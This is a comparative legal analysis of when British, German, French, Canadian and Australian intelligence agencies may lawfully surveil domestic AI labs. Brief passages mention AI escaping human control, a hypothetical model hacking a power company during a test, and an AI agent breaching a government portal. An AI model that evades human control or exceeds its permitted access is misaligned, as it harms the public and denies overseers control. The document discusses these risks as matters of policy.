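Parliament limits each intelligence agency to a list of purposes and requires warrants for its most intrusive methods. British law has no equivalent of the "United States person", so a London AI company is protected from surveillance only when the surveillance would serve none of those purposes, or when a warrant would be unnecessary or excessive.

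British law is stricter than American law in some ways and looser in others. The NSA can intercept messages inside China without a judge's permission, but GCHQ, the British eavesdropping agency, needs a warrant to intercept even DeepSeek's messages if it does so in Britain. On the other hand, a British minister and judge could approve a wiretap on a lab that has no link to a foreign power, which the American surveillance court can't do.

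### What each agency is for

MI5, officially the Security Service, works mainly inside the United Kingdom. It does roughly the same work against spies as the FBI, but its officers can't make arrests and rely on the police to do so. MI6 collects intelligence overseas, mostly from human sources.

Two statutes set out the agencies' functions, the *Security Service Act 1989* for MI5 and the *Intelligence Services Act 1994* for MI6 and GCHQ:

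| | National security | The economy | Serious crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MI5** | Protects against threats from anywhere | Only threats from people outside the British Islands | Supports the police |
| **MI6** | Only information and tasks relating to people outside the British Islands | The same | The same |
| **GCHQ** | No geographical limit | Only in relation to people outside the British Islands | No geographical limit |

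The British Islands are the United Kingdom, the Channel Islands and the Isle of Man. The limit depends on where the people behind a threat are, not their nationality. If a company in China planned to ruin a British chip designer by stealing its work, MI5 could treat the plan as an economic threat. MI5 could not do the same if a London lab's products were about to put a million British office workers out of a job, because the people responsible would be in London.

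Like the NSA, GCHQ helps to secure computers as well as breaking into them. It advises the government, companies and the public on protecting information, mostly through its National Cyber Security Centre.

The head of each agency must ensure that the agency obtains only the information it needs for its functions. An MI5 officer who collected a lab's test results out of curiosity would break this rule, even if an employee had volunteered them. The agencies also must not act to further the interests of a British political party.

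Neither statute defines "national security", and the courts have not defined it narrowly. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v Rehman* (2001), the House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted that a threat to national security could be indirect and gave the government wide discretion to decide what security requires.

### How MI5 gets a warrant

If MI5 suspected an engineer at a London start-up of passing code to Russian intelligence and wanted to read his email, it would apply to the Home Secretary for a targeted interception warrant. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 allows such a warrant on three grounds: national security, serious crime, and economic well-being where that also matters to national security. The economic ground covers only information about the acts or intentions of people outside the British Islands.

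The minister must consider the warrant necessary on one of these grounds and proportionate to what MI5 hopes to achieve. Reading one engineer's email for six months might be proportionate, while reading every employee's probably would not be. The minister must also consider whether a less intrusive method would work.

A judicial commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge, must then approve the decision. Officials call this the "double lock". The commissioner checks whether the minister's decision was lawful and reasonable, which is an easier test to pass than whether the commissioner would have made the same decision. In an emergency the warrant can take effect at once, but a commissioner must review it within three working days.

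A warrant can cover someone who has done nothing wrong if their messages would help protect national security. It can name a person, an organisation or a set of premises, so a whole company can be the subject. Under the Act, a trade union's activities in Britain are not enough on their own to justify a warrant, but there is no similar clause for companies.

MI5 needs the same double approval to hack into the company's computers. It needs only a property warrant under the 1994 Act to enter the company's offices secretly, and a minister can issue one without a commissioner's prior approval. MI5 may also carry out such an entry for MI6 or GCHQ when the job falls outside MI5's functions. It needs only internal approval to recruit one of the engineers as an informant. These differences are hard to defend, since an informant in a lab's research team could reveal much more than a month of the lab's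 email.

The double lock also depends on MI5 being candid, because nobody argues the target's side before the commissioner. In 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, found that MI5 had for years stored intercepted data in breach of the rules and had been slow to disclose this to the officials and judges who relied on its assurances. MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, acknowledged in October 2025 that the courts had since "justly criticised" the agency in other cases.

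A British lab can complain to the tribunal without first proving that anyone has intercepted its messages. The challengers in the American *Clapper* case lost because they lacked such proof. But if the tribunal finds that MI5 did nothing unlawful, it normally won't reveal whether there was any surveillance.

### Bulk collection and people in Britain

The agencies also have bulk powers, which the Court of Appeal described as "not directed at particular individuals" in UK Judiciary's *R Liberty v Secretaries of State Judgment* (2023). For example, GCHQ can copy a huge amount of traffic from an undersea cable and search it later. The minister must consider the warrant necessary for national security, and analysts may examine the material only for operational purposes specified in the warrant.

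The main aim of bulk interception must be to collect messages that people outside the British Islands send or receive. Every email between Google DeepMind's London office and Google's headquarters in California qualifies. Messages between two Londoners may also be collected if they travel through a cable that GCHQ is intercepting.

An analyst needs a targeted examination warrant, approved by a minister and a commissioner, to search bulk data and read the messages of someone she knows to be in the British Islands. American civil liberties groups want a similar rule for Section 702 searches. The British rule depends on where a person is, regardless of nationality, so it protects a Chinese engineer while he is in London but not a British engineer who has moved to Paris.

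The rule has two gaps that matter for AI companies. It covers the content of messages but not the records of who contacted whom and when, which the agencies can also collect in bulk from telephone and internet companies inside Britain. It also protects only individuals, so an analyst might not need the extra warrant to search for the codename of a lab's unreleased model, though she would still have to show that the search was necessary for one of the specified purposes.

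The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 loosened some of the rules, including those on bulk personal datasets, which contain information about large numbers of people, most of them of no interest to the agencies. Previously the agencies needed a warrant to keep any such dataset. Now a commissioner can approve a whole category of datasets in which people have "low or no reasonable expectation of privacy", and the agency can add datasets to it without asking again. The agencies had complained that the old rules made it harder for them than for private companies to train AI on public data. David Anderson, a lawyer and member of the House of Lords who reviewed the law for the government in 2023, recommended the change. Privacy groups objected that people don't give up their privacy by posting something online.

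A collection of published AI papers, with the authors' names and employers, would probably fall into the looser category. An agency could use it to notice that a team at a British lab had suddenly stopped publishing, which may mean the team has found something valuable.

The 2024 Act also lets the government order a telecommunications company to give advance notice of changes that would make lawful surveillance harder. The legal definition of a telecommunications company is broad and might cover one that runs a chatbot and stores its users' conversations. If so, the company might have to warn the government before introducing encryption it could not unlock itself. Apple and other technology companies argued that Britain could use this power to delay security improvements for customers worldwide. The power does not require anyone to report how capable a model is.

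### Could MI5 intercept Google DeepMind?

Google DeepMind is headquartered in London. American law would let the NSA target DeepMind's British company as a foreign organisation, but MI5 must treat it as a domestic one.

If the Home Secretary merely wanted to know how advanced DeepMind's unreleased models were, a warrant for MI5 to intercept the company's communications would almost certainly be unlawful. The economic ground would not apply, since the information would be about researchers in London, and building a powerful model is not a crime, so the only remaining ground would be national security. MI5's function is to protect the country against threats, and a successful company isn't a threat simply because its product could be dangerous, though MI5's lawyers might argue that a model capable of shutting down the power grid matters to national security whoever owns it. The warrant would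 also have to be necessary, which would be harder to show because DeepMind already lets government scientists test its models.

Human rights law would strengthen DeepMind's position. In *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights held that the right to respect for the home can protect a company's offices, after French inspectors seized documents from construction firms without a judge's permission. The Human Rights Act 1998 requires British ministers and agencies to respect that right.

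The answer could change if, for example, an employee told MI5 that a model had broken into a real power company's network during a test, and that managers were hiding this from the government's testers. The government would then have evidence of a threat, and asking the company would already have failed. A minister and a commissioner could lawfully approve interception even if no foreign state was involved.

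The economic ground depends on whom the information is about, and the target can be anywhere, so DeepMind's American ownership could expose its London office to interception. If MI5 suspected that Google executives in California were planning to cut British hospitals off from a model the hospitals depended on, it could in principle ask to intercept the office's communications, as long as the plan also affected national security. The damage to relations with Washington would probably deter ministers more than the statute would.

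The British agencies also can't avoid these rules by asking the NSA to intercept messages for them. Under the 2016 Act, they need a targeted warrant before asking any foreign agency to intercept the messages of someone they believe to be in the British Islands. This rule does not stop the NSA from volunteering information about DeepMind that it collected on its own initiative.

### Advice from MI5 and tests by government scientists

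Most of MI5's open contact with technology companies goes through its National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which gives them non-binding advice on protecting themselves. *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* (McCallum, 2025) lists examples, including how to guard supply chains, intellectual property and buildings against theft, sabotage and drones, and how to tell whether a tempting job advert is really an approach from a foreign spy. A lab that asks how to protect its model weights will probably have to explain where it keeps them and who can use them, so MI5 also learns about the lab.

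If a foreign state obtains a lab's secrets, MI5 can investigate with the police. The National Security Act 2023 made it a crime to obtain or disclose trade secrets for a foreign power, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. Prosecutors would have to prove the link to that power, and the espionage case against Linwei Ding in California failed on that point.

The government learns about the models themselves mainly through the AI Security Institute, a civilian research body it set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) said it had more than a hundred technical experts. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have all given the institute access to models before release, and DeepMind has signed a new research agreement with it. The institute also studies models that anyone can download. It found that two recent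 Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier.

Like its American counterpart, CAISI, the institute has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says that in October 2026 the institute was testing the latest generation of models after working with developers and the US government. The institute has to stay on good terms with the companies it examines, and *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes its position as delicate as calls for regulation grow.

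The intelligence agencies are asking for access too. Constantin's *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines* (2026) reports that MI6's chief, Blaise Metreweli, told a conference in Doha on 5 December that "released models cannot be recalled" and asked labs to let outsiders test their models before release. Inquisitr's *MI6 chief Blaise Metreweli warns of 'potentially catastrophic risks' from AI* (2026) quotes her as saying, "We're with the labs." Most of the leading labs are American, so they fall within MI6's job of gathering information about people abroad. Her public appeal suggests how much Britain relies on their goodwill.

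The institute can share what it learns with MI5 fairly easily. Section 19 of the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 lets anyone give an intelligence agency information it needs for its functions without breaching a duty of confidence. Despite the Act's title, the information need not concern terrorism. Data protection law still applies, but it protects personal data rather than company secrets. A DeepMind engineer could therefore tell MI5 about a dangerous unreleased model even if they had signed a confidentiality agreement. New York's rules on sharing labs' reports seem more cautious.

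Labs may have to report more under changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that the government was considering in October 2026. The bill is meant to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities. The changes would require reports of serious AI incidents, near misses and cases in which an AI system escapes human control. The Cabinet Office had not settled the details, so it was unclear whether labs would have to report, or only the services that use their models. Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

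### Notice of investments

The government can require information about who is buying a British AI company. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, a buyer must notify the government before taking more than 25% of the shares or votes in a company that works in one of 17 sensitive fields, including AI. If the buyer doesn't, the deal is void, and the buyer can be fined up to 5% of its worldwide turnover or £10 million, whichever is higher. Individuals can go to prison for up to five years.

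Unlike American investment reviews, the Act applies to domestic buyers as well as foreign ones. A London bank that bought a third of a London AI start-up might have to notify the Cabinet Office.

The original regulations covered only companies that used AI to identify people, objects or events, to control advanced robots, or for cybersecurity. A developer of general-purpose models would probably qualify, since its models can do all three to some extent. In 2025 the government consulted on revising the definitions, partly because companies had complained that the definitions covered too many harmless deals.

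When officials review a deal, they can demand relevant information from the company and share it with other public bodies to protect national security. They can also block the deal or attach conditions. In 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensor technology to a Chinese company because the technology could have military uses.

The Act does not cover Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind, because it applies only to deals completed after 11 November 2020. If Google bought another British lab today, officials could ask about the lab's work before approving the sale. If they approved it without conditions, the Act would give them no regular way to follow the lab's progress afterwards.

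### Threats from AI itself

In October 2025, McCallum said that MI5 needed to study "potential future risks from non-human, autonomous AI systems" that might evade human control. He thought it would be reckless to ignore these risks, though he stressed that he was not predicting a Hollywood film scenario and that AI might never "mean" any harm.

The 1989 Act seems broad enough to cover an AI system that acts on its own. It makes MI5 responsible for protecting national security and uses the words "in particular" to introduce espionage, terrorism and other threats as examples. An AI system that disabled the electricity grid would threaten national security even if nobody had instructed it to do so. MI5's economic function is narrower because it covers only threats from the actions or intentions of "persons", and software is not a person. If an AI system caused a financial crash on its own,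 MI5 would have to treat the crash as a matter of national security or leave it to the financial regulators.

Parliament almost certainly wasn't thinking of such systems in 1989, and the broad wording leaves AI companies more open to surveillance. If the danger comes from a model, the lab that built it is the obvious place to look for evidence. MI5 can't intercept DeepMind's communications just to see how good its models are, but how likely a model is to escape control is a national security question, and much of the evidence would be the same. A warrant would have to name the company, its staff or its premises, even if they had done nothing wrong. The lab's main protection would then be the requirement to try less intrusive methods first.

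By October 2026 McCallum was more alarmed. *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026) reports him saying that people had never before faced "an actor which is smarter than we are". He also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre inside MI5, with experts from the AI Security Institute, the National Cyber Security Centre and the National Crime Agency, which fights organised crime. The centre is meant to "separate the bluster from the realities" and give ministers a single assessment in place of competing ones from different departments. On the same day, OpenAI told a parliamentary committee that more incidents involving rogue AI might come to light.

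The centre is a sensible way to use scarce expertise, but it blurs the line between testing and intelligence work. A lab that lends a model to the AI Security Institute deals with civilian scientists who have no power over it, but some of the institute's experts now work inside an agency that can apply for a warrant. If labs think a worrying test result could lead to a warrant, they may become more reluctant to share their models.

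## Germany, France, Canada and Australia compared

If a country's leading AI company won't tell the government what it is building, the law in Germany, Canada and Australia almost certainly bars intelligence agencies from finding out in secret unless they suspect a threat such as spying. French law is more permissive because it lets agencies use surveillance to promote the country's major economic and scientific interests as well as to defend them.

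### Germany

Germany's Federal Intelligence Service (BND) collects information about other countries that matters to German foreign and security policy. DeepL, a Cologne company that develops AI translation software, might know something useful about its Chinese competitors. But DeepL's own research would not give the BND information about a foreign country, so the BND has no mandate to investigate it.

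The BND Act also protects German companies explicitly. When the BND intercepts foreign telecommunications in bulk, it may not collect the messages of German citizens, people in Germany or "domestic legal persons", which include companies. If the filters miss one of DeepL's emails, the BND must delete it at once unless the email points to a serious danger, for instance to someone's life. The protection depends on a company's location rather than its ownership, so it covers DeepL even though the company's investors have included American funds such as IVP and Bessemer Venture Partners.

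Parliament wrote this rule into the Act in 2016. Before then, the BND's only legal basis for monitoring foreigners abroad was the general description of its tasks, according to a 2021 bill published by the Bundestag, the lower house of Parliament. The French organisation Reporters sans frontières and seven individuals challenged the 2016 rules in the Federal Constitutional Court. In May 2020 the court held that German agencies must respect the privacy of communications even when they spy on foreigners abroad. The NSA is under no such constitutional rule when it intercepts the messages of DeepSeek's engineers in China. Parliament rewrote the Act in 2021 to comply with the judgment and kept the protection for German companies.

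The court did not ban bulk surveillance. In *Bundesverfassungsgericht entscheidet über BND-Gesetz*, the Humanistische Union welcomes the protection of foreigners but complains that the BND can still monitor foreign communications on a huge scale without suspecting anyone.

Foreign companies benefit unevenly from the ruling. Reporters sans frontières could sue because Germany has to treat organisations from other EU countries like its own. The French AI company Mistral could presumably do the same. OpenAI probably could not, although its employees could complain about the interception of their own messages.

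The court also required the BND to check the search terms it receives from foreign partners. Without such checks, a foreign agency could get around the rules by using the BND's equipment to look for a German lab's messages. In 2015 *Der Spiegel* reported that the NSA had for years been giving the BND search terms aimed at European targets, including the aerospace company EADS.

### Wiretaps inside Germany

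A separate law, the G 10 Act, governs wiretaps inside the country. It is named after Article 10 of the constitution, which protects private communications. Both the BND and the domestic service, the Federal Office for the Protection of the Constitution (BfV), can use the act.

To tap a DeepL engineer's phone, the BfV would need facts suggesting that he was planning or had committed one of a list of serious crimes, such as working for a foreign spy service. Wanting to learn about the company's unreleased models would not be enough. The Interior Ministry would issue the order, and the G 10 Commission, an independent panel, would have to approve it. The order could also cover a DeepL phone line that the engineer was using.

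The BfV's broader remit would not cover an ordinary AI company with a powerful product either. The agency investigates attempts to undermine the democratic constitution, foreign spying in Germany, and political violence that endangers the country's foreign interests. It could investigate a lab whose managers were plotting to overthrow the government, for example.

### The German reform of 2026

On 13 November 2026 the Bundestag passed a major reform of both services by 309 votes to 190 (*Bundestag beschließt Nachrichtendienstreform*, 2026). Part of it was urgent because the Constitutional Court had given the government until the end of the year to fix the BND's rules on communications between Germany and other countries (beck-aktuell, *Nachrichtendienstreform beschlossen*, 2026). The government also wanted to rely less on foreign agencies, whose tips had been decisive in stopping several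 terrorist attacks.

The first public draft ran to 707 pages, and interested groups had ten days to comment. Peter Schantz, a lawyer and former senior official, examined it for a civil liberties organisation. He found in *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf des Gesetzes zur Reform der Nachrichtendienste* (2026) that the July draft listed "disruptive technologies", with AI as an example, among the fields in which the BND should look for threats. The government added in its explanatory notes that AI developments could endanger the basic structure of the economy or society.

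Schantz objects that AI does not always have the connection to foreign affairs that the constitution requires. In 2020 the Constitutional Court said that Parliament could have the BND detect dangers from abroad early, but only dangers that could affect Germany's position among other states. Parliament could not put the BND in charge of internal security generally. A Chinese model that could break into German power stations would meet that test, but the effect of DeepL's products on German translators would not.

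The draft still banned collecting purely domestic communications, except to stop cyberattacks, avert danger or protect the person concerned. DeepL's emails to a customer in Tokyo would have less protection. The G 10 Act lets the BND search such cross-border traffic only for a fixed list of dangers, such as terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons, and AI is not on the list. The draft required only a "substantial threat", which Schantz thinks could mean almost anything. The BND would therefore have more reasons to collect the emails, but it would still have to be seeking information about a foreign country, so it could not search them merely to follow DeepL's progress.

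An AI company might be most exposed to monitoring just after being hacked. Under the draft, the BND could secretly break into a hacked cloud company's systems and copy part of them if asking openly would spoil the investigation. A lab that lets customers run models on its computers might count as a cloud company. The BND would be looking for traces of the hackers, but the copy could easily contain the lab's own files. Schantz considers this disproportionate because the victim has usually done nothing to deserve it and mainly needs help securing its systems.

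Another part of the draft allowed the BND to hack telecommunications companies in Germany if a foreign company controlled them. Schantz gives Vodafone and O2 as examples. The drafters assumed that foreign parent companies would tell their subsidiaries not to cooperate. Schantz doubts that such a crude assumption can justify secret hacking when the government could order the company to cooperate and fine it for refusing.

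The governing parties amended the bill shortly before the vote. Leisegang and Biselli (2026), in *An welchen Stellen Union und SPD die Geheimdienstreform ausbauen*, report that the amendments allowed the BfV to target organised crime and left the BND able to enter private homes inside Germany. The BfV can also request information from businesses such as payment companies, online platforms and carmakers, according to beck-aktuell. A company that runs a popular chatbot might count as an online platform. The BfV would most likely ask such a company about a suspicious customer, as American agencies can, rather than about its next model.

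Much of the political argument was about the separation of spying from police work, a German principle that resembles the American ban on police powers for the CIA. Hausding (2026) reports in *Bundestag reformiert das Nachrichtendienstrecht* that Clara Bünger of the Left party accused the government of creating a "new German secret police". Konstantin von Notz, a Green, agreed that the BND needed to match its partners abroad but called the plans for spying inside Germany excessive. Nina Warken, the minister responsible for the BND, replied that Germany had too often left its security to its allies and that the reform also strengthened oversight.

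German industry seems less worried about becoming a target than about getting too little protection or too much paperwork. In its *Stellungnahme Zum Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts* (2026), the Federation of German Industries (BDI) welcomed the draft intelligence reform bill's references to the economy, science and critical technologies. Bitkom, which represents digital companies, accepted that the intelligence services needed more powers but warned that the new measures must not make computer systems less secure.

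### France

Like Britain, France restricts its agencies mainly by purpose and has no protected category of citizens and companies. The Internal Security Code, which Parliament expanded in 2015, allows the agencies to use surveillance to collect intelligence for the "defence and promotion" of seven "fundamental interests". These include national defence, the prevention of terrorism and "major economic, industrial and scientific interests".

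Mistral, which trains general-purpose models in Paris, is an obvious example of such an interest. In September 2025 the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML invested €1.3 billion in it for a stake of about 11%. American funds and Bpifrance, the French state's investment bank, have also invested. The Code has no provision on a company's shareholders, so Mistral would have the same protection if ASML owned all of it.

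Most surveillance to protect Mistral would target someone other than the company itself. If France's domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, suspected that a foreign rival had planted an employee there, it could ask to tap that employee's phone. Unlike American agents seeking a FISA wiretap, it would not have to show that a foreign government was behind the plan. The DGSI also publishes regular warnings for companies about the tricks that foreign competitors and spies use.

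The wording seems broad enough to cover Mistral itself in some circumstances. Suppose the government heard that Mistral's founders were secretly negotiating to move the company's best researchers and models to California. Losing them could damage a major scientific interest, and the Code does not require the government to suspect the founders of a crime or of working for anyone else. On the same facts, officials in the United States and Canada could not lawfully wiretap a company for intelligence purposes, and officials in Britain would need to show that the plan also threatened national security.

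The agencies would still have to show that the surveillance was necessary and proportionate. Under the Code, "threats, risks and stakes" for one of the seven interests must justify any intrusion. Curiosity about Mistral's next model would probably not be enough, especially since the government has other ways to ask. Bpifrance is an investor in Mistral, and in January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use the company's technology. France also has a national institute for testing AI, INESIA, which the prime minister's defence and security secretariat helps to run. But if Mistral refused to talk and officials believed it was about to release something dangerous, the Code would give them a plausible basis for monitoring the company.

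In France, a wiretap begins with a written request from a minister. The National Commission for the Control of Intelligence Techniques (CNCTR) then gives an opinion, normally within 24 hours, and the prime minister decides. The commission has nine members: four parliamentarians, four judges from the two highest courts and a technical expert. An ordinary authorisation lasts up to four months and can be renewed.

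The prime minister can authorise surveillance against the commission's advice, but since 2021 the commission has had to refer any such case to the Council of State, the highest administrative court, which must rule within 24 hours. The surveillance can't begin before the ruling unless the prime minister declares an emergency. If the commission agrees with the prime minister, no court reviews the request in advance.

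In France, Mistral could ask the intelligence oversight commission (CNCTR) to check whether anyone was illegally monitoring it, and could then go to the Council of State. Neither body would tell Mistral about lawful surveillance. The Internal Security Code gives extra protection to members of parliament, judges, lawyers and journalists, but not to companies or researchers.

Mistral's staff have less protection when they are abroad. France has looser rules for communications that people send or receive outside the country. Under these rules, the prime minister can authorise the surveillance of whole regions or organisations. The rules do include some protection, but mostly for people who use French phone numbers and accounts while in France. A Mistral engineer in California with an American phone could fall outside that protection, even if she was French.

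### Canada

Canada gives companies the clearest protection of the four countries. The Communications Security Establishment (CSE), Canada's counterpart to the NSA, may not direct its foreign intelligence work "at a Canadian or at any person in Canada". Its governing Act, which took effect in 2019, defines a Canadian as a citizen, a permanent resident or a corporation "incorporated or continued" under Canadian law. A company "continues" when it moves its legal home from one jurisdiction to another.

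Cohere, a Toronto company that develops language models for businesses, is incorporated in Canada. Its investors have included the American chipmakers Nvidia and AMD as well as Canadian pension funds, but ownership is not part of the CSE's definition of a Canadian corporation. If Cohere moved its incorporation to Delaware, it would no longer meet that definition, although its Toronto staff would keep their own protection.

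The CSE may still use publicly available information about Cohere, except where Canadians have a reasonable expectation of privacy. It may also help defend Cohere's network if the company asks in writing and the defence minister designates its systems as important to the government. As in the United States, the agency would then see much more with the company's consent than it could lawfully collect in secret.

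The Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) works inside the country. Its main relevant power is to investigate suspected threats to Canada's security, which its Act defines as spying and sabotage, harmful foreign interference, serious political violence and attempts to overthrow the government by force. CSIS may collect only what is "strictly necessary". It could investigate a Cohere engineer who was passing secrets to Russia, or Cohere itself if it was helping him. A new model would not by itself be a threat under this definition, even if it was extremely good at hacking.

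The other power lets CSIS collect foreign intelligence inside Canada for the defence or foreign minister. It covers foreign states and non-Canadian individuals and companies, but the Act bars CSIS from directing this work at citizens, permanent residents or Canadian corporations. If the foreign minister wanted to know what a visiting Chinese AI delegation was planning, CSIS could try to find out, perhaps by bugging a hotel room. Under this power, it could not bug Cohere's office to learn Cohere's side of a deal with the delegation, even if the delegation was meeting there.

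A Federal Court judge must approve wiretaps and other intrusive searches by CSIS. The constitution would also protect the AI company Cohere. In *Hunter v. Southam* (1984), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled for a newspaper company whose offices government investigators had searched, holding that the government normally needs advance approval from someone independent. The defence minister authorises the CSE's interception programmes for up to a year, but the Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge, must agree that the minister's conclusions are reasonable.

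Canadian agencies have tried to get around a similar limit with help from abroad. In 2013 a Federal Court judge, Richard Mosley, ruled that CSIS had breached its duty of candour by obtaining warrants to monitor Canadians overseas without telling the court that it would ask foreign agencies to do some of the interception. The case was about individuals suspected of being threats, but asking an ally for help would be just as tempting if the target were a company that the CSE could not legally monitor.

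### What CSIS can now tell Cohere

Until 2024, CSIS could rarely share classified information with companies. Its officers could have warned Cohere in general terms that Chinese spies were interested in AI, but they would have struggled to tell it which of its projects the spies wanted. Parliament changed this in June 2024 with Bill C-70, a law against foreign interference.

CSIS may now give a company information that helps it resist threats to Canada's security, provided CSIS has already given the information to a federal department whose work makes it relevant. The information may not include personal details about other Canadians or people in Canada, or name another Canadian company. So CSIS could tell Cohere that a foreign agency was trying to copy one of its models and describe the method. But it could not use this power to name a Canadian supplier the spies had already broken into,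 or a Cohere employee it suspected of helping them. The public safety minister can approve wider disclosures in the public interest.

The amendments do not require Cohere to give CSIS anything in return for a warning, though CSIS may learn about the company from the conversation that follows, as MI5 does when it advises British labs.

Bill C-70 also lets a judge order a company to keep or hand over specific information that CSIS needs for an investigation. Cohere might receive an order for a suspect's conversations with one of its models. Courts had held that CSIS's power to collect foreign intelligence stopped at the border, so it could not collect a foreign diplomat's emails if they were on a server abroad. The bill lets CSIS collect such emails from within Canada, but CSIS still cannot use this power to target Canadian companies.

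### Australia

Australia's foreign intelligence agencies may collect intelligence on Australians only with a minister's permission. The Intelligence Services Act 2001 applies this rule to the Australian Signals Directorate, which intercepts communications, and to the Australian Secret Intelligence Service, which recruits human sources abroad. The minister must be satisfied that the person is probably involved in a listed activity, such as acting for a foreign power, threatening security, spreading weapons of mass destruction or committing certain serious crimes. If the activity is a threat to security, the Attorney-General must also agree.

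In Australia, the term "Australian person" means a citizen or a permanent resident. The definition of a permanent resident appears to include companies incorporated in Australia, unless a foreign power controls their activities. A start-up in Sydney would therefore have the same protection as its founder, but a Chinese state company's Sydney subsidiary would not.

Whether the start-up is an "Australian person" may not matter much, because the Act also limits these agencies' functions. They collect intelligence about people and organisations outside Australia, and may act only where such people or organisations affect the country's security, foreign relations or economic well-being. What a Sydney lab is building for its own customers does not meet these conditions either way.

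The domestic service is the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO). Its Act defines "security" as protecting Australia and its people from:

- espionage
- sabotage
- politically motivated violence
- the promotion of violence between communities
- attacks on the defence system
- foreign interference

The definition also covers serious threats to the country's borders and Australia's duty to help other countries with these matters. It does not include the economy or dangerous technology. It fits poorly when an AI system breaks into a government computer by mistake, as an OpenAI agent did with a Medicare portal in June 2026, because perhaps nobody intended to spy or do damage.

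ASIO must normally suspect a phone's user of activities that harm security before it can tap the phone, but it can search a company's premises or computers without suspecting the company. The Attorney-General can issue a warrant if the search would substantially help ASIO collect intelligence on an important security matter. If ASIO believed that Chinese spies had hidden software in the Sydney lab's network, it could ask for a warrant to enter the network secretly, even though the lab was the victim. It could not get a warrant simply to measure how good the lab's models were.

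ASIO can also collect foreign intelligence inside Australia, including intelligence that matters to the economy. Until 2021 it could not get a foreign intelligence warrant to collect information about an Australian. Parliament then made an exception for Australians acting for a foreign power, which is close to the American rule on foreign agents. The exception could cover an Australian lab secretly training models for a foreign army, but not one that only sold chatbots abroad.

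Most of these warrants don't need a judge's approval, and Australia has no national bill of rights that a company could use to challenge them. The main check is the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, who can enter the agencies' offices, demand documents and question staff under oath. The Inspector-General reviews surveillance after a minister has approved it and can't veto a warrant in advance.

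To encourage companies to share information about cyberattacks, Australia has since late 2024 limited how the government can use what they voluntarily tell the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD). Regulators generally can't use the information to fine a company for poor security, but the law doesn't protect the company from criminal prosecution. A lab whose model weights were stolen could therefore ask the ASD for help with less fear of being fined.

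### Which differences would change the outcome?

The table covers the main rules in each country. The German entries describe the system before the 2026 reform. According to Görlitz (2026), in *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts*, the reform moves approval of domestic wiretaps from the G 10 Commission to the Independent Control Council.

| | Germany | France | Canada | Australia |
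|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Protected category** | Citizens, people in Germany and domestic legal persons | None by nationality, but stricter rules for people in France | Citizens, permanent residents, Canadian corporations and anyone in Canada | Citizens and permanent residents |
| **Do companies count?** | Yes, if based in Germany | Not as a separate category | Yes, if incorporated in Canada | Apparently, if incorporated in Australia and not under a foreign power's control |
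| **Permitted purposes at home** | Countering extremism, foreign spying and listed serious crimes | Seven national interests, including major economic and scientific ones | Countering threats to security; foreign intelligence about non-Canadians | Security as defined in the ASIO Act; foreign intelligence |
| **Who authorises** | Interior Ministry for domestic wiretaps; BND president for foreign bulk interception | Prime minister | Federal Court for CSIS; defence minister for the CSE | Attorney-General for ASIO; the responsible minister for foreign agencies |
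| **Who reviews** | G 10 Commission; Independent Control Council; a parliamentary panel | CNCTR; Council of State | Intelligence Commissioner for the CSE; a review agency for both | Inspector-General; a parliamentary committee |

The purposes for which each country's law allows surveillance matter most. If Cohere, DeepL and a Sydney lab each refused to describe an unreleased model, the Canadian, German and Australian governments would have no lawful reason to spy on them, whoever had to sign the warrant. If Mistral refused, the French government could at least argue that it had a lawful reason, because French law includes a broader purpose. The CNCTR might still disagree, but the question would be whether monitoring Mistral is proportionate, not whether France may do it at all.

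It makes little difference whether the law explicitly mentions companies. Canada's law mentions them twice and Australia's includes them only through a definition, but neither country's agencies may treat a domestic company's research as foreign intelligence. The explicit wording helps mainly in mixed cases. If Cohere were building a model with a Saudi partner, for example, the CSE could target the partner but could not direct its activities at Cohere.

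Canada and Australia treat foreign-controlled companies differently, which could matter for a few AI companies. If a Chinese state company set up an AI subsidiary in Ontario, the subsidiary would be a Canadian corporation, so the CSE could not target it, and CSIS could investigate it only if it suspected a threat. The same subsidiary in Sydney would lose its protection as an "Australian person". Canada's rule is easier to apply because the CSE does not have to determine who controls a company, but a hostile government could exploit it.

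Where a company does its work also affects its protection, especially in France. Canadian law protects Cohere as a corporation even if it trains its models in Virginia, and Germany's BND has to avoid DeepL's messages wherever it finds them. Mistral's protection depends more on where its people are and which phones and accounts they use. A French lab that moved its most secret work abroad could make that work easier for the French government to monitor.

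Who approves a warrant usually matters little when the law gives no grounds for one, but it could decide a borderline case. If each government had one unreliable tip that a lab's chief executive was working for Russia, a Canadian judge might demand better evidence, while an Australian minister worried about an embarrassing leak might sign the warrant. Independent approval protects a lab most when the facts are uncertain, as they usually are at the start of a spy investigation.

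None of these laws protects a lab from other countries' agencies. The BND can treat Canada's Cohere as a foreign company, as the CSE can Germany's DeepL. Germany's ban on economic espionage stops the BND from intercepting Cohere's messages to help DeepL compete, but not from intercepting them for a genuine security reason. If an ally then volunteered what it had learned about a lab in a government's own country, that government would have to decide whether its rules allowed it to keep the information.

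## Could an AI company or its AI agents become a lawful target?

The American government can lawfully spy on an American AI company if a foreign government controls the company or if the company knowingly works for one. It can also search or wiretap the company to investigate a crime. Each route needs different proof:

| | What the government must show | Who approves | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
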